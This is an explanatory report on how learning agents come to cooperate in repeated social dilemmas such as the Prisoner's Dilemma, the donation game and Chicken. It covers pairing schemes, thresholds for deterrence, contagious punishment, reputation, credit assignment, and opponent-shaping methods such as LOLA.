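# Meeting the same partner again: retaliation, reputation and cooperation among learning agents

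## Background: social dilemmas, learning agents and pairing schemes

In a population of twenty learning agents that play a simple game in pairs, one agent exploits its partner in round 1. It then plays each of the other eighteen agents once before meeting the same partner again in round 20. If that partner retaliates, meaning that it responds to the earlier act with a harmful or uncooperative one, the exploiter bears the loss, but nineteen rounds after the act. Whether this prospect deters an agent depends on how much weight it gives to rewards that far ahead. An agent that learns by trial and error must also learn from its own rewards that the loss in round 20 was connected to round 1, despite the eighteen unrelated games in between.

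Biologists and economists have long studied direct reciprocity, in which individuals treat a partner according to how that partner treated them. In most of their models, successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that a strategy's success in such models does not show that individuals can learn to cooperate from their own experience.

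### Three games

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all of them would be better off if none did. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the story of the two prisoners comes from Albert Tucker. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A lone defector gets the temptation payoff T, two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and a lone cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S, with T > R > P > S. The values below come from *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), and each cell lists the row agent's payoff first.

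| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). If both agents defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For repeated play, researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two agents cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as they would by always cooperating.

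In the donation game, an agent either cooperates, giving its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself (b > c > 0), or defects, giving nothing at no cost.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Defect** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting always saves exactly c. With b = 3 and c = 1, adding one point to every cell produces the first table. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) uses a similarly shifted version, with c added to every payoff. The shift is harmless as long as every agent plays the same number of games. Theorists like the donation game because the ratio c/b fully describes the temptation to defect, which keeps the thresholds for deterrence simple.

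Chicken has a different order of payoffs, T > R > S > P, so that mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both sides. The moves are hawk and dove. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these values:

| | Partner plays dove | Partner plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Rachum and colleagues measure an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it plays hawk, the move that reduces the other agent's reward. Defection also reduces the other agent's reward. In the first table, it lowers the partner's reward by three points whichever move the partner makes. In the donation game, the defector only withholds a gift, so "selfish" describes the act better than "aggressive", but the partner still gets b points less than if the defector had cooperated.

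The games differ more in how much an agent loses by retaliating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game, defecting is the better move in any single round, so a victim loses nothing in that round by retaliating. In Chicken, a victim that answers hawk with hawk gets −10, whereas it would have lost only 2 by yielding, so retaliating is worthwhile only if it brings some later benefit.

### Strategies for repeated play

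When a game repeats, an agent can base its next move on earlier ones. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) write each strategy with a one-round memory as a list of four moves, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which gives sixteen strategies. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the agent's own previous move comes first.

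| Strategy | Rule | After CC, CD, DC, DD |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Defect in every round | D, D, D, D |
| Always-cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C, C, C, C |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate at first, then copy the partner's last move | C, D, C, D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until either agent defects, then defect for good | C, D, D, D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate if both agents made the same move last time, otherwise defect | C, D, D, C |

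Tit-for-Tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Its later record is weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a set of anniversary tournaments was held in 2004 and 2005, and Tit-for-Tat finished fourteenth out of fifty in the one that most closely replicated Axelrod's.

One weakness of Tit-for-Tat is that it handles mistakes badly. If two agents both play it and one defects by accident, they then take turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional errors, they average (T + R + P + S)/4, which is 2 points a round in the first table, no better than two agents that move at random. If both play grim trigger, the accident ends cooperation for good. If both play win-stay-lose-shift, they both defect in the next round, then return to cooperation because their moves matched. Learning agents make such "mistakes" all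 the time because they try out random moves to learn.

All of these rules except the two unconditional ones refer to the previous round, on the assumption that the partner stays the same. If partners change, a conditional rule has to refer to the previous meeting with the current partner, and an agent can follow it only if it recognises that partner and remembers what happened.

### How an independent learner learns

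*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent observes a state and takes an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The designer decides what the state includes, and this limits what the agent can do. Meylahn and Schäfer's agents see both moves of the previous round, while Rachum and colleagues' agents see only which opponent they face. Rachum and colleagues' agents can therefore learn to attack one opponent and yield to another, but their policies cannot react to what an opponent did last time.

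The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward in one round and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the opening case the loss in round 20 enters the return from round 1 with weight γ¹⁹. That is about 0.83 if γ is 0.99, and about 0.14 if γ is 0.9.

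Q-learning, the method that Anastassacos and colleagues use, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent values defection in some state at 12. It defects, receives 4, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the reward and the discounted value of the next state add up to 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, to 12.1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. Anastassacos and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for play. Each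 update directly uses only the reward just received and the estimates for the next state, so a loss nineteen rounds later can affect the estimate for defecting only through the estimates for the states in between. This is an example of credit assignment, the general problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In REINFORCE, the version that Russell and colleagues analyse, an agent cooperates with some probability x. After each episode, which is a fixed run of rounds, the algorithm raises x for each round in which the agent cooperated and lowers x for each round in which it defected. Each change is proportional to the total reward from that round to the end of the episode. A single change is noisy because the total includes rewards from rounds that the move didn't affect. On average, x rises only if cooperating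 leads to a higher total than defecting. Actor-critic methods add a value estimate to guide these changes. Rachum and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method.

An independent learner applies one of these methods while treating the other agents as a fixed part of its environment, even though they are learning too. An agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 4, but once the partner has learned to defect, the same move in the same state brings 1. An agent's expected return can therefore change even when its own policy and the game stay the same (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025)). Because this makes old experience misleading, Anastassacos and colleagues emptied each agent's memory after every episode so that it trained only on recent games.

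The same limitation affects how a learner values its own actions. One effect of a defection is what the victim learns from it, and the defector can take this into account only if the consequences appear in the rewards it records. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that designers typically train agents to improve their own policies without regard to how their actions shape the later learning of others, and that independently trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at first defected continuously. But Meylahn and Schäfer found that two Q-learners that see the previous round can spend most of their time in cooperative strategies, given suitable payoffs and learning settings.

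### Who meets whom

A pairing scheme is the rule that decides who plays whom in each round. Fixed pairing puts the same two agents together every round, as in Meylahn and Schäfer's model. Random rematching pairs agents at random each round, regardless of what they did before. Rachum and colleagues, for example, split their six agents into random pairs for every game of Chicken.

Under history-dependent pairing, past actions affect who meets whom, because agents choose their partners or leave them. Under one simple rule, Out-for-Tat, an agent leaves a partner who defects and stays with one who cooperates. In Russell and colleagues' version, a pair stays together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the agent draws a new opponent from the population. Anastassacos and colleagues gave their agents more choice. Each agent sees every other agent's latest move and picks an agent to play, which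 cannot refuse. A defector in such a population may lose out even if its victim never retaliates, if cooperative partners go elsewhere.

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that later partners can use. It can spread even when agents cannot choose their partners, and it lets a third party retaliate on the victim's behalf.

### Re-encounter, continuation and discounting

The re-encounter probability, p, is the chance that an agent meets a particular earlier partner in a given round. It is 1 under fixed pairing and 1/(N − 1) under uniform random rematching of N agents, so 1/19 for twenty agents and 1/5 for six. The gap is the number of rounds from one meeting of a pair to the next. It is always 1 for a fixed pair and 19 in the opening case. When twenty agents rematch at random, it averages 19, but single gaps vary widely. Under history-dependent pairing, p varies with what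 the agents do.

The continuation probability is the chance that the game goes on for another round, whoever the partner is. The discount factor γ is the weight a learner gives to a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. The two are easy to treat as the same quantity, often with good reason. Albrecht and colleagues interpret γ in two equivalent ways, as a weight on later rewards or as the chance that the process continues after a given step. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise treats the choice between these interpretations as making little mathematical difference.

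If two agents only ever play each other, every further round is another meeting between them, so the probability of meeting again does not need to be specified separately. In a population it does, because an agent's next round may be with a different partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the odds of meeting again with the old observation that people are more courteous in a village than in a metropolis. Life goes on just as long in a metropolis, but people are less likely to run into the same person again.

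With twenty agents, random rematching and a continuation probability of 0.95, the game ends after each round with probability 0.05. It continues and pairs the same two agents again with probability 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05. In the remaining 90 per cent of cases, it continues with both agents matched to other partners, and the two may still meet in a later round. Because the game is as likely to end as to pair them again after each round, they have a 50 per cent chance of ever meeting again, compared with 95 per cent for a fixed pair.

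Raising γ gives distant losses more weight but does not make them more frequent. Over 1,000 rounds, any given pair of the twenty agents meets about 53 times, whatever the value of γ, and each agent can learn how the other responds only from those meetings.

A high γ also does not help if the return stops too early. Rachum and colleagues set γ to 0.99, but each pair plays only one game per episode, so the return an agent maximises ends before it meets anyone again. Later retaliation can therefore affect the agent only by changing its policy in a later round of training.

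## The chance of meeting again and the force of a threat

Suppose for now that each agent already knows how the others will respond to anything it does, so it has nothing to learn. Retaliation then deters a selfish act if the later loss, after discounting, is larger than the immediate gain.

### The threshold for a fixed pair

In the donation game, an agent that defects once against a Tit-for-Tat partner saves the cost c. At their next meeting the partner defects in return, and the agent goes without the benefit b. If the agent cooperates in that second game, the partner then goes back to cooperating and the episode is over. The agent has gained c now and lost b one round later, so cooperating is the better choice if

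γ > c/b.

Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton made this kind of condition famous in 1981. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, so even a rather impatient agent meets it.

Grim trigger, which defects forever once its partner has defected, has the same threshold. A defector gets b once and nothing afterwards, while an agent that keeps cooperating gets b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperating yields more exactly when γ > c/b. Permanent punishment does not lower the threshold because the defector also saves c in every round. Each time it saves c, it loses b one round later, so longer punishment only repeats the same trade.

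*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives a more general condition. It applies when agents respond to a deviation by switching permanently to an outcome that neither would leave on its own, such as mutual defection. The threat deters deviation if the one-time gain from deviating is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the loss in each later round.

The condition is much stricter in Chicken with the payoffs given earlier. Playing hawk against a dove earns 5 instead of 0. If the victim then plays hawk forever and the aggressor yields, the aggressor loses 2 at every later meeting, so γ must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71, for the threat to deter the attack. A single hawkish reply would not deter even a perfectly patient aggressor, who would gain 5 from the attack and lose only 2 from the reply. The victim is willing to carry out the permanent threat if the aggressor yields, since it then earns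 5 each time, but not if the aggressor keeps fighting.

### The threshold under random rematching

Under random rematching, games with other partners do not affect this comparison as long as those partners do not respond to what happened in the pair. Each pair then plays its own repeated game, with pauses between meetings. The threshold is still c/b, but the agent has to compare it with the weight of the next meeting instead of that of the next round.

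The pair meets again in the next round with probability p, and that meeting has weight γ. With probability (1 − p)p the pair has to wait two rounds, and the weight is γ². Adding up all the possible gaps gives the effective discount factor:

pγ + (1 − p)pγ² + (1 − p)²pγ³ + … = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 1/(N − 1), this becomes γ / (γ + (1 − γ)(N − 1)). The figures below are original calculations from this formula, not published results. They are based on the assumptions that every agent plays in every round, pairing is uniformly random and nobody knows of a last round. Agents are also assumed to recognise each partner, remember their last game together and always retaliate in the next one, and only the victim is assumed to retaliate.

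| Agents | Effective discount factor, γ = 0.99 | Smallest b/c that deters | Effective discount factor, γ = 0.9 | Smallest b/c that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 0.009 | 112 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, retaliation by the victim deters agents with γ = 0.99 in populations of up to just under 200. With γ = 0.9 it already fails at twenty agents, where the effective discount factor is 0.32, just below the threshold of 1/3. In Chicken, where the threshold is 0.71, retaliation deters agents with γ = 0.99 in a population of twenty but not in one of a hundred.

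Population size and patience enter the formula only through (1 − γ)(N − 1)/γ, so reducing 1 − γ to a tenth of its value offsets a roughly tenfold increase in population. Wolitzky states the general rule that grim trigger, played separately against each partner, can sustain cooperation if (1 − γ)N is small, meaning that each pair meets often relative to how quickly the agents discount the future.

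An agent that cheats all its partners gains more than one that cheats a single partner, but its losses grow in proportion, so the threshold does not change. Wolitzky describes a similar result by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston for firms that compete in several identical markets.

The spread of the gaps between meetings matters as well as their average. With γ = 0.9, a later loss had a weight of about 0.14 under the strict rotation in the opening case. Random rematching of twenty agents has the same average gap but gives a weight of 0.32, because some gaps are short and a short gap adds more weight than a long one takes away. If c/b were 1/4, the threat of retaliation would deter these agents under random rematching but not under strict rotation.

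### Contagious punishment

So far, only the victim has retaliated. If other agents also respond, a defector can suffer without ever meeting the victim again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that this does not require excessive patience. The agents in these models cannot recognise one another, so the argument that cooperation depends on meeting the same partner again seems not to apply.

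The mechanism is a version of grim trigger aimed at everybody. Each agent cooperates until it meets a defection, and from then on it defects against every partner. Suppose one of twenty agents defects in round 1. In round 2 the defector and its victim both defect, and unless they meet each other, they turn two more agents into defectors. Camera and Gioffré (2014) note in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that the number of defectors can at most double each round, so it takes at least five rounds to reach all twenty. It usually takes somewhat longer, because defectors increasingly meet one another. Once all twenty are defecting, the original defector has nobody left to exploit.

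With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the defector can expect to meet about four cooperators in all, including its first victim. Discounted, those meetings are worth about 10 points, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. Contagion therefore deters these agents, although retaliation by the victim alone just failed to. In this population of twenty, contagion works from a γ of about 0.75, while victim-only retaliation needs about 0.905. (These figures too are an original calculation.)

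Contagion also works far better in large populations than separate punishment by each victim. It spreads exponentially at first, so the time it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of N. When the population grows from 20 agents to 1,000, the minimum number of rounds about doubles, from five to ten, while the average gap between two meetings of the same pair rises from 19 rounds to 999. According to Wolitzky, contagion requires (1 − γ) log N to be small, whereas separate punishment requires (1 − γ)N to be small. Agents must still be more patient in larger populations, and Camera and Gioffré show that they must also be more patient when the temptation to defect is greater.

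The threat also depends on agents being willing to spread the punishment. The calculation above shows only that no agent wants to defect first, which makes the strategies a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. But an agent that has just met a defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, since each partner it spares slows the collapse and leaves more cooperators around. The threat is credible only if cooperating with defectors lowers an agent's payoff enough to outweigh this benefit.

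Kandori dealt with the problem by requiring that loss to be large. Camera and Gioffré calculate that a loss of N − 2 times the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection is enough at any degree of patience. For twenty agents with b = 3 and c = 1, that is 36 points, but an agent that cooperates with a defector loses only 1. A smaller loss can be enough when agents are less patient, so the strategy does not necessarily fail here, but it is not guaranteed to work in general.

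Ellison's solution was to make the punishment milder. In one version, all agents see the same random number each round, and when it is high enough they all return to cooperation. Since the collapse is no longer permanent, agents have less reason to slow it down, but also less reason to avoid starting it. Camera and Gioffré find that if punishment continues from one round to the next with probability q, the minimum discount factor must be divided by q. A q of 0.9 raises the minimum in the example from 0.75 to 0.83.

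With restarts, an accidental defection causes only a temporary collapse, whereas in the simple version it eventually ends cooperation in the whole population. Ellison showed that, with restarts, cooperation remains nearly efficient when mistakes are rare. However, Wolitzky points out that this holds for a given population as the error rate becomes very small, not for a given error rate as the population grows. An error rate of one in a thousand produces an accident about every fifty rounds among twenty agents, but about one per round among a thousand. Learning agents choose random moves much more often than that. At the 5 per cent rate that Anastassacos and colleagues used, a group of twenty cooperating agents would produce an accidental defection every other round on average.

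Agents that always defect do even more damage, because their defections do not stop. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, argue that any large population probably contains a few agents that do not respond to incentives as the theory assumes, and that a small share of such agents can break contagious equilibria. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya that covers every strategy available to anonymous agents. If each agent has a fixed chance, however small, of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a sufficiently large population fall close to those of mutual defection, no matter how patient the other agents are.

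If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of being a permanent defector, there will be about ten of them, though seven or thirteen would not be unusual. If an ordinary agent starts defecting all the time, the population behaves almost exactly as it would with one more permanent defector. The agent keeps the payoff it would have given up by cooperating, and changes very little about how others treat it.

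Recognition solves this problem only if pairs meet often enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved that even when agents recognise their partners, cooperation collapses in every equilibrium if (1 − γ)N is large. An agent observes one partner's move per round, so keeping track of everyone takes on the order of N rounds, and any reward or punishment comes too late to matter. The chance of meeting again therefore regains much of its importance in large populations with a few stubborn defectors, unless agents can learn about each other in some other way.

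### Records of past conduct

A public record can supply that information. If every partner can see that an agent defected, whichever partner it meets in the next round can punish it. The punishment is then weighted by γ again instead of the effective discount factor, and population size no longer affects the weight.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a donation game in which no pair meets twice. If everyone sees every action, cooperation can be an equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b, the same threshold as for a fixed pair. They get the same condition when only the recipient sees the donor's action and reports it truthfully to everyone else.

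Zhu and colleagues also state that if only the two participants know what happened, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium. Kandori and Ellison reached the opposite conclusion about private experience, but in a finite population whose members keep meeting. An endless game in which no pair meets twice needs an endless supply of new partners, and in such a population contagion has practically no chance of getting back to the agent that started it. The result of Zhu and colleagues should therefore not be applied to twenty agents that are rematched repeatedly.

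It is harder to say how much a record must contain. A list of an agent's own past moves does not distinguish an agent that exploited a cooperator from one that punished a defector. If both look equally bad, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record.

Whether cooperation survives this depends on how much an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, g, and how much it saves by defecting against a defector, l. Both defections damage the agent's record by the same amount. The agent will cooperate with cooperators only if the loss from this damage is greater than g, and it will punish defectors only if the loss is less than l. Both conditions can hold only if g is smaller than l.

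Heller and Mohlin studied this with very patient agents that see a random sample of their partner's past moves, in a population that includes a few committed agents. When g is larger than l, always defecting is the only equilibrium that survives when committed agents are present, however many past moves the other agents can see. When g is smaller, cooperation can survive if agents see at least two moves. They cooperate if the sample contains no defections and defect if it contains two or more. If it contains one, some cooperate and some defect.

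Small changes in the payoffs can therefore determine whether a record of past moves can support cooperation. With Axelrod's tournament payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), g is 2 and l is 1, so it cannot do so in this model. In the donation game, g and l both equal c, which is exactly the boundary case. Heller and Mohlin's impossibility result does not apply there, but an agent whose record gives it just enough reason to cooperate with a cooperator also has just enough reason to cooperate with a defector. Results about simple reputations in the donation game may not carry over to other Prisoner's Dilemmas.

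More context helps in some games. Heller and Mohlin find that if agents see what both sides did in each sampled interaction, cooperation can survive when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is less than half of what the cooperator loses. In the donation game, that means b > 2c. Cooperation can survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma if agents are shown less and see only how their partner behaved towards cooperators, because punishing a defector then does not appear on the punisher's record.

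Wolitzky, drawing partly on work with Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg, describes a two-label system that also works for any Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that agents are patient enough. An agent is Good if both sides made the same move in each of its past games, and otherwise it is permanently Bad. Two Good agents cooperate, and all other pairs defect. A Good agent can punish a Bad one and stay Good, since both defect. But an agent that cooperates and is exploited also becomes Bad. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky found that this kind of cooperation can withstand small amounts of noise when agents live long enough. They also found that much simpler records are enough if agents can refuse to play, since refusing, unlike defecting, does not look like exploitation.

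### Equilibria and learners

All these results show that if agents already behave in a certain way, none of them has a reason to change, but they don't explain how the agents would come to behave that way. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in every one of these games. Wolitzky notes that theorists usually assume agents coordinate on the desired equilibrium, and says he knows of no work on whether coordination gets harder in larger groups playing repeated games.

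The same gap exists for a fixed pair. Geng and colleagues derive γ > c/b as a condition for grim trigger to be stable among Q-learners, but stability only means that learners already close to grim trigger stay close to it. Independent learners that begin by defecting have no cooperation to lose, so they can't learn from the threat of losing it. If the threat works, agents that already cooperate experience the punishment only when one of them defects by accident or while exploring. Under contagious punishment, a single such defection may end cooperation across the whole population.

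## Linking an act to the retaliation that follows

Suppose twenty agents play the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.99 under random rematching, and nineteen of them respond to each defection by defecting the next time they meet the defector. The twentieth would earn more by cooperating, since each defection saves it 1 point but loses it about 2.5 points later, after discounting. But it starts without this information and has to learn the link between defection and retaliation from a record of only its own moves and rewards.

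A partner can retaliate in two ways. It may follow a conditional rule such as Tit-for-Tat, in which case a defection changes its moves while its policy stays the same. If the pair meets again before the episode ends, the loss from retaliation is part of the return that the learner tries to maximise. Alternatively, the partner may learn from being exploited and adopt a less cooperative policy. Many learning agents update their policies only after an episode ends, so this loss comes in a later episode and isn't counted in the return for the original defection. The learner's algorithm then attributes the loss to what the learner did in the later episode.

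*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this difference matters. In the game Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. One agent learned selfishly. The other four earned an extra reward for matching how much the selfish agent had recently helped others. The selfish agent began to clean, and the group earned far more than five selfish agents did. In a control experiment, the four agents instead learned to copy the selfish agent's policy over many episodes, and the group did no better than a selfish one. Eccles and colleagues explain that this copying does not respond to what the selfish agent does during an episode, so that agent gets no feedback.

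The form of the retaliation also affects how well a partner learns from it. Eccles and colleagues suspect that a partner learns more from a sharp switch from cooperation to defection than from the gradual matching their own agents used. An unforgiving response can also be hard to learn from. Tit-for-Tat rewards every return to cooperation, but grim trigger rewards none after the first defection, so an agent that starts out defecting against it can discover the value of cooperating only in the first meetings of each episode.

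### Noise from the games in between

Even when the partner responds within the episode, the gap between meetings makes the response hard to detect. A Monte Carlo method such as REINFORCE credits a move with the total reward that followed it. If twenty agents play in strict rotation, the total up to the next meeting contains nineteen later rewards. Only the last reflects the retaliation, and the other eighteen add noise.

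A heuristic calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that the learner cuts the return exactly at the next meeting, that it ignores discounting, and that the later rewards vary independently, each with variance σ². The return then has variance (N − 1)σ². Let d be the true difference between the average returns from cooperating and defecting. To detect it, the learner needs d to be about twice the standard error of its estimate, which takes

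n = 8(N − 1)σ²/d²

samples of each move. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defection saves 1 and later costs 3, so d is 2. If all four outcomes of the game are equally likely, σ² is 2.5, and n comes to 5(N − 1).

The number of rounds needed grows faster if the learner keeps separate values for each partner, because it meets each partner only once every N − 1 rounds. It then needs 10(N − 1)² rounds.

| | 2 agents | 20 agents |
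|---|---|---|
| Later rewards in the return | 1 | 19 |
| Samples needed of each move | 5 | 95 |
| Rounds needed with one value for all partners | 10 | 190 |
| Rounds needed with separate values for each partner | 10 | 3,610 |

The ratios are more reliable than the absolute numbers because real rewards are not independent and the other agents may change their policies while the learner is collecting samples. Random rematching gives the same average gap as rotation, but the uneven gaps add noise unless the learner measures rewards relative to their average.

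Discounting shrinks both the noise and the loss that the learner has to detect. With γ = 0.99, the twenty-agent figure rises from 95 samples to about 143. The number of samples needed rises far more near the threshold for deterrence. With 190 agents and random rematching, cooperating still earns more points than defecting at γ = 0.99, but only by about 0.03 per act, compared with 1.97 for a fixed pair. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,000 times as many samples as for the fixed pair, even if the noise were no greater. An incentive to cooperate can therefore exist in a population where no learner could realistically detect it.

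Assuming that the return ends at the next meeting favours small groups. A real learner has no information about which later reward matters, so it usually adds up rewards far beyond that meeting. With γ = 0.99, a long discounted return contains as much noise as about 49 undiscounted rewards, whether the population has two agents or twenty. A fixed pair then no longer has less noise, though it still meets nineteen times as often as any given pair in a population of twenty.

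Noise can stop learning. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language-model agents to negotiate over coins whose value to each agent depended on a random deal. They compared each game only with others that had the same deals, which cancelled out the luck, and the agents averaged about 41 points a round. Without this comparison, learning stalled and the agents reached only 27. Actor-critic methods also reduce noise by subtracting a predicted reward, but this removes only the part that the agent can predict.

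### Remembering who was wronged

One-step methods such as Q-learning use one reward at a time, so they never sum the eighteen unrelated rewards, but the difficulty then lies in the state.

Suppose that the state shows only the current partner and what happened at the last meeting with it. The learner defects against agent 7 and then meets agent 12. The new state describes agent 12, so it is the same as if the learner had cooperated with agent 7. When the learner meets agent 7 again, it is in a bad state, but no chain of estimates links that state back to the defection. Q-learning will therefore value the defection only for its immediate gain.

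To preserve the link between an act and the retaliation that follows, the state has to record whether the learner defected against each other agent at their last meeting. With N agents, that makes 2^(N−1) combinations, or 2 for a pair and 524,288 for twenty agents. The state must also show which of the nineteen partners the learner is facing, which brings the total to almost 10 million. An agent that stores a separate value for each state would need at least that many rounds to visit them all. If the agent learns as it plays, each update also moves the loss back only one state, so the loss takes many passes to reach the original defection.

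Most of these combinations are unnecessary if each pair's game is independent of the others. The value of a state is then a sum of nineteen separate terms, one for each partner. A designer who knows this can run a separate learner for each partner, count only the meetings with that partner as steps, and use the effective discount factor in place of γ. This removes the games in between from the calculation and reduces the noise to that of a fixed pair. In the example above, the learner would need about 190 rounds instead of 3,610. But the designer has then built in what the agent was supposed to learn, that only this partner will respond. This assumption is false under contagious punishment or a shared reputation. A neural network may discover a similar shortcut by itself, but it is not guaranteed to. Both approaches require the agent to recognise its partners.

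### Shaping how a partner learns

Neither remedy helps when the partner retaliates by changing its policy between episodes. A longer memory still covers only the current episode, and the retaliation comes in a later one. The learner needs to account for how its behaviour changes what the partner learns. Methods that choose an agent's behaviour with this effect in mind are called opponent shaping.

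The first well-known method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. A naive learner moves θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹, treating θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step of its own, and maximises the return it expects after that step. Its update is

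θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ and η are the two agents' step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to θ¹ and θ². The naive update ends after the second term. In the LOLA term, ∇₂V¹ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent's own return, while ∇₁∇₂V² measures how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. Multiplied together, they give the effect of the agent's policy on its own return through the partner's learning.

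LOLA's extra term has no effect in a single-round donation game. (The calculation is original to this report.) Let x be the agent's probability of cooperating and y its partner's. The partner's return is V² = bx − cy. Raising y lowers that return at rate c, whatever x is, so ∇₁∇₂V² is zero and LOLA behaves exactly like a naive learner. The term can teach a partner to cooperate in this game only when the game repeats and the agent's policy responds to what the partner did earlier in the episode, because the partner then gains something by cooperating.

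In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, the LOLA term is nonzero even in a single round. If x and y are now the probabilities that the agent and its partner play hawk, V² = 5y − 2x − 13xy, so ∇₁∇₂V² is −13. The more often the agent plays hawk, the more the partner learns to yield. The agent gains when the partner yields, so the LOLA term always pushes it towards more aggression. Taking a partner's learning into account makes an agent better at getting what it wants, which may not be cooperation.

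LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with γ = 0.96 and one fixed pair. Over 50 training runs, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and mostly learned Tit-for-Tat, while two naive learners averaged −1.98. These agents could calculate their returns exactly. When they had to estimate them from play, LOLA agents still averaged −1.17. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner did better than its partner, scoring −1.28 to the partner's −1.54.

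*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three practical limits of LOLA: it assumes that the agent knows the partner's learning rule, relies on very noisy derivative estimates, and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's updates. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA also assumes a naive partner, which is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why LOLA nevertheless worked. Their agents watched a partner learn over many episodes and received credit for rewards that came after its updates. Against naive learners, these agents developed extortion, a way of playing that makes it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate while the extorter takes the larger share. When two of these extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to become more cooperative.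 A population that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but one made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. LOLA combines the effects of both kinds of partner, since it shapes an imaginary naive learner that starts from the policy of a real LOLA agent. When the imaginary learner took many steps instead of a few, cooperation broke down because each agent tried to extort the other.

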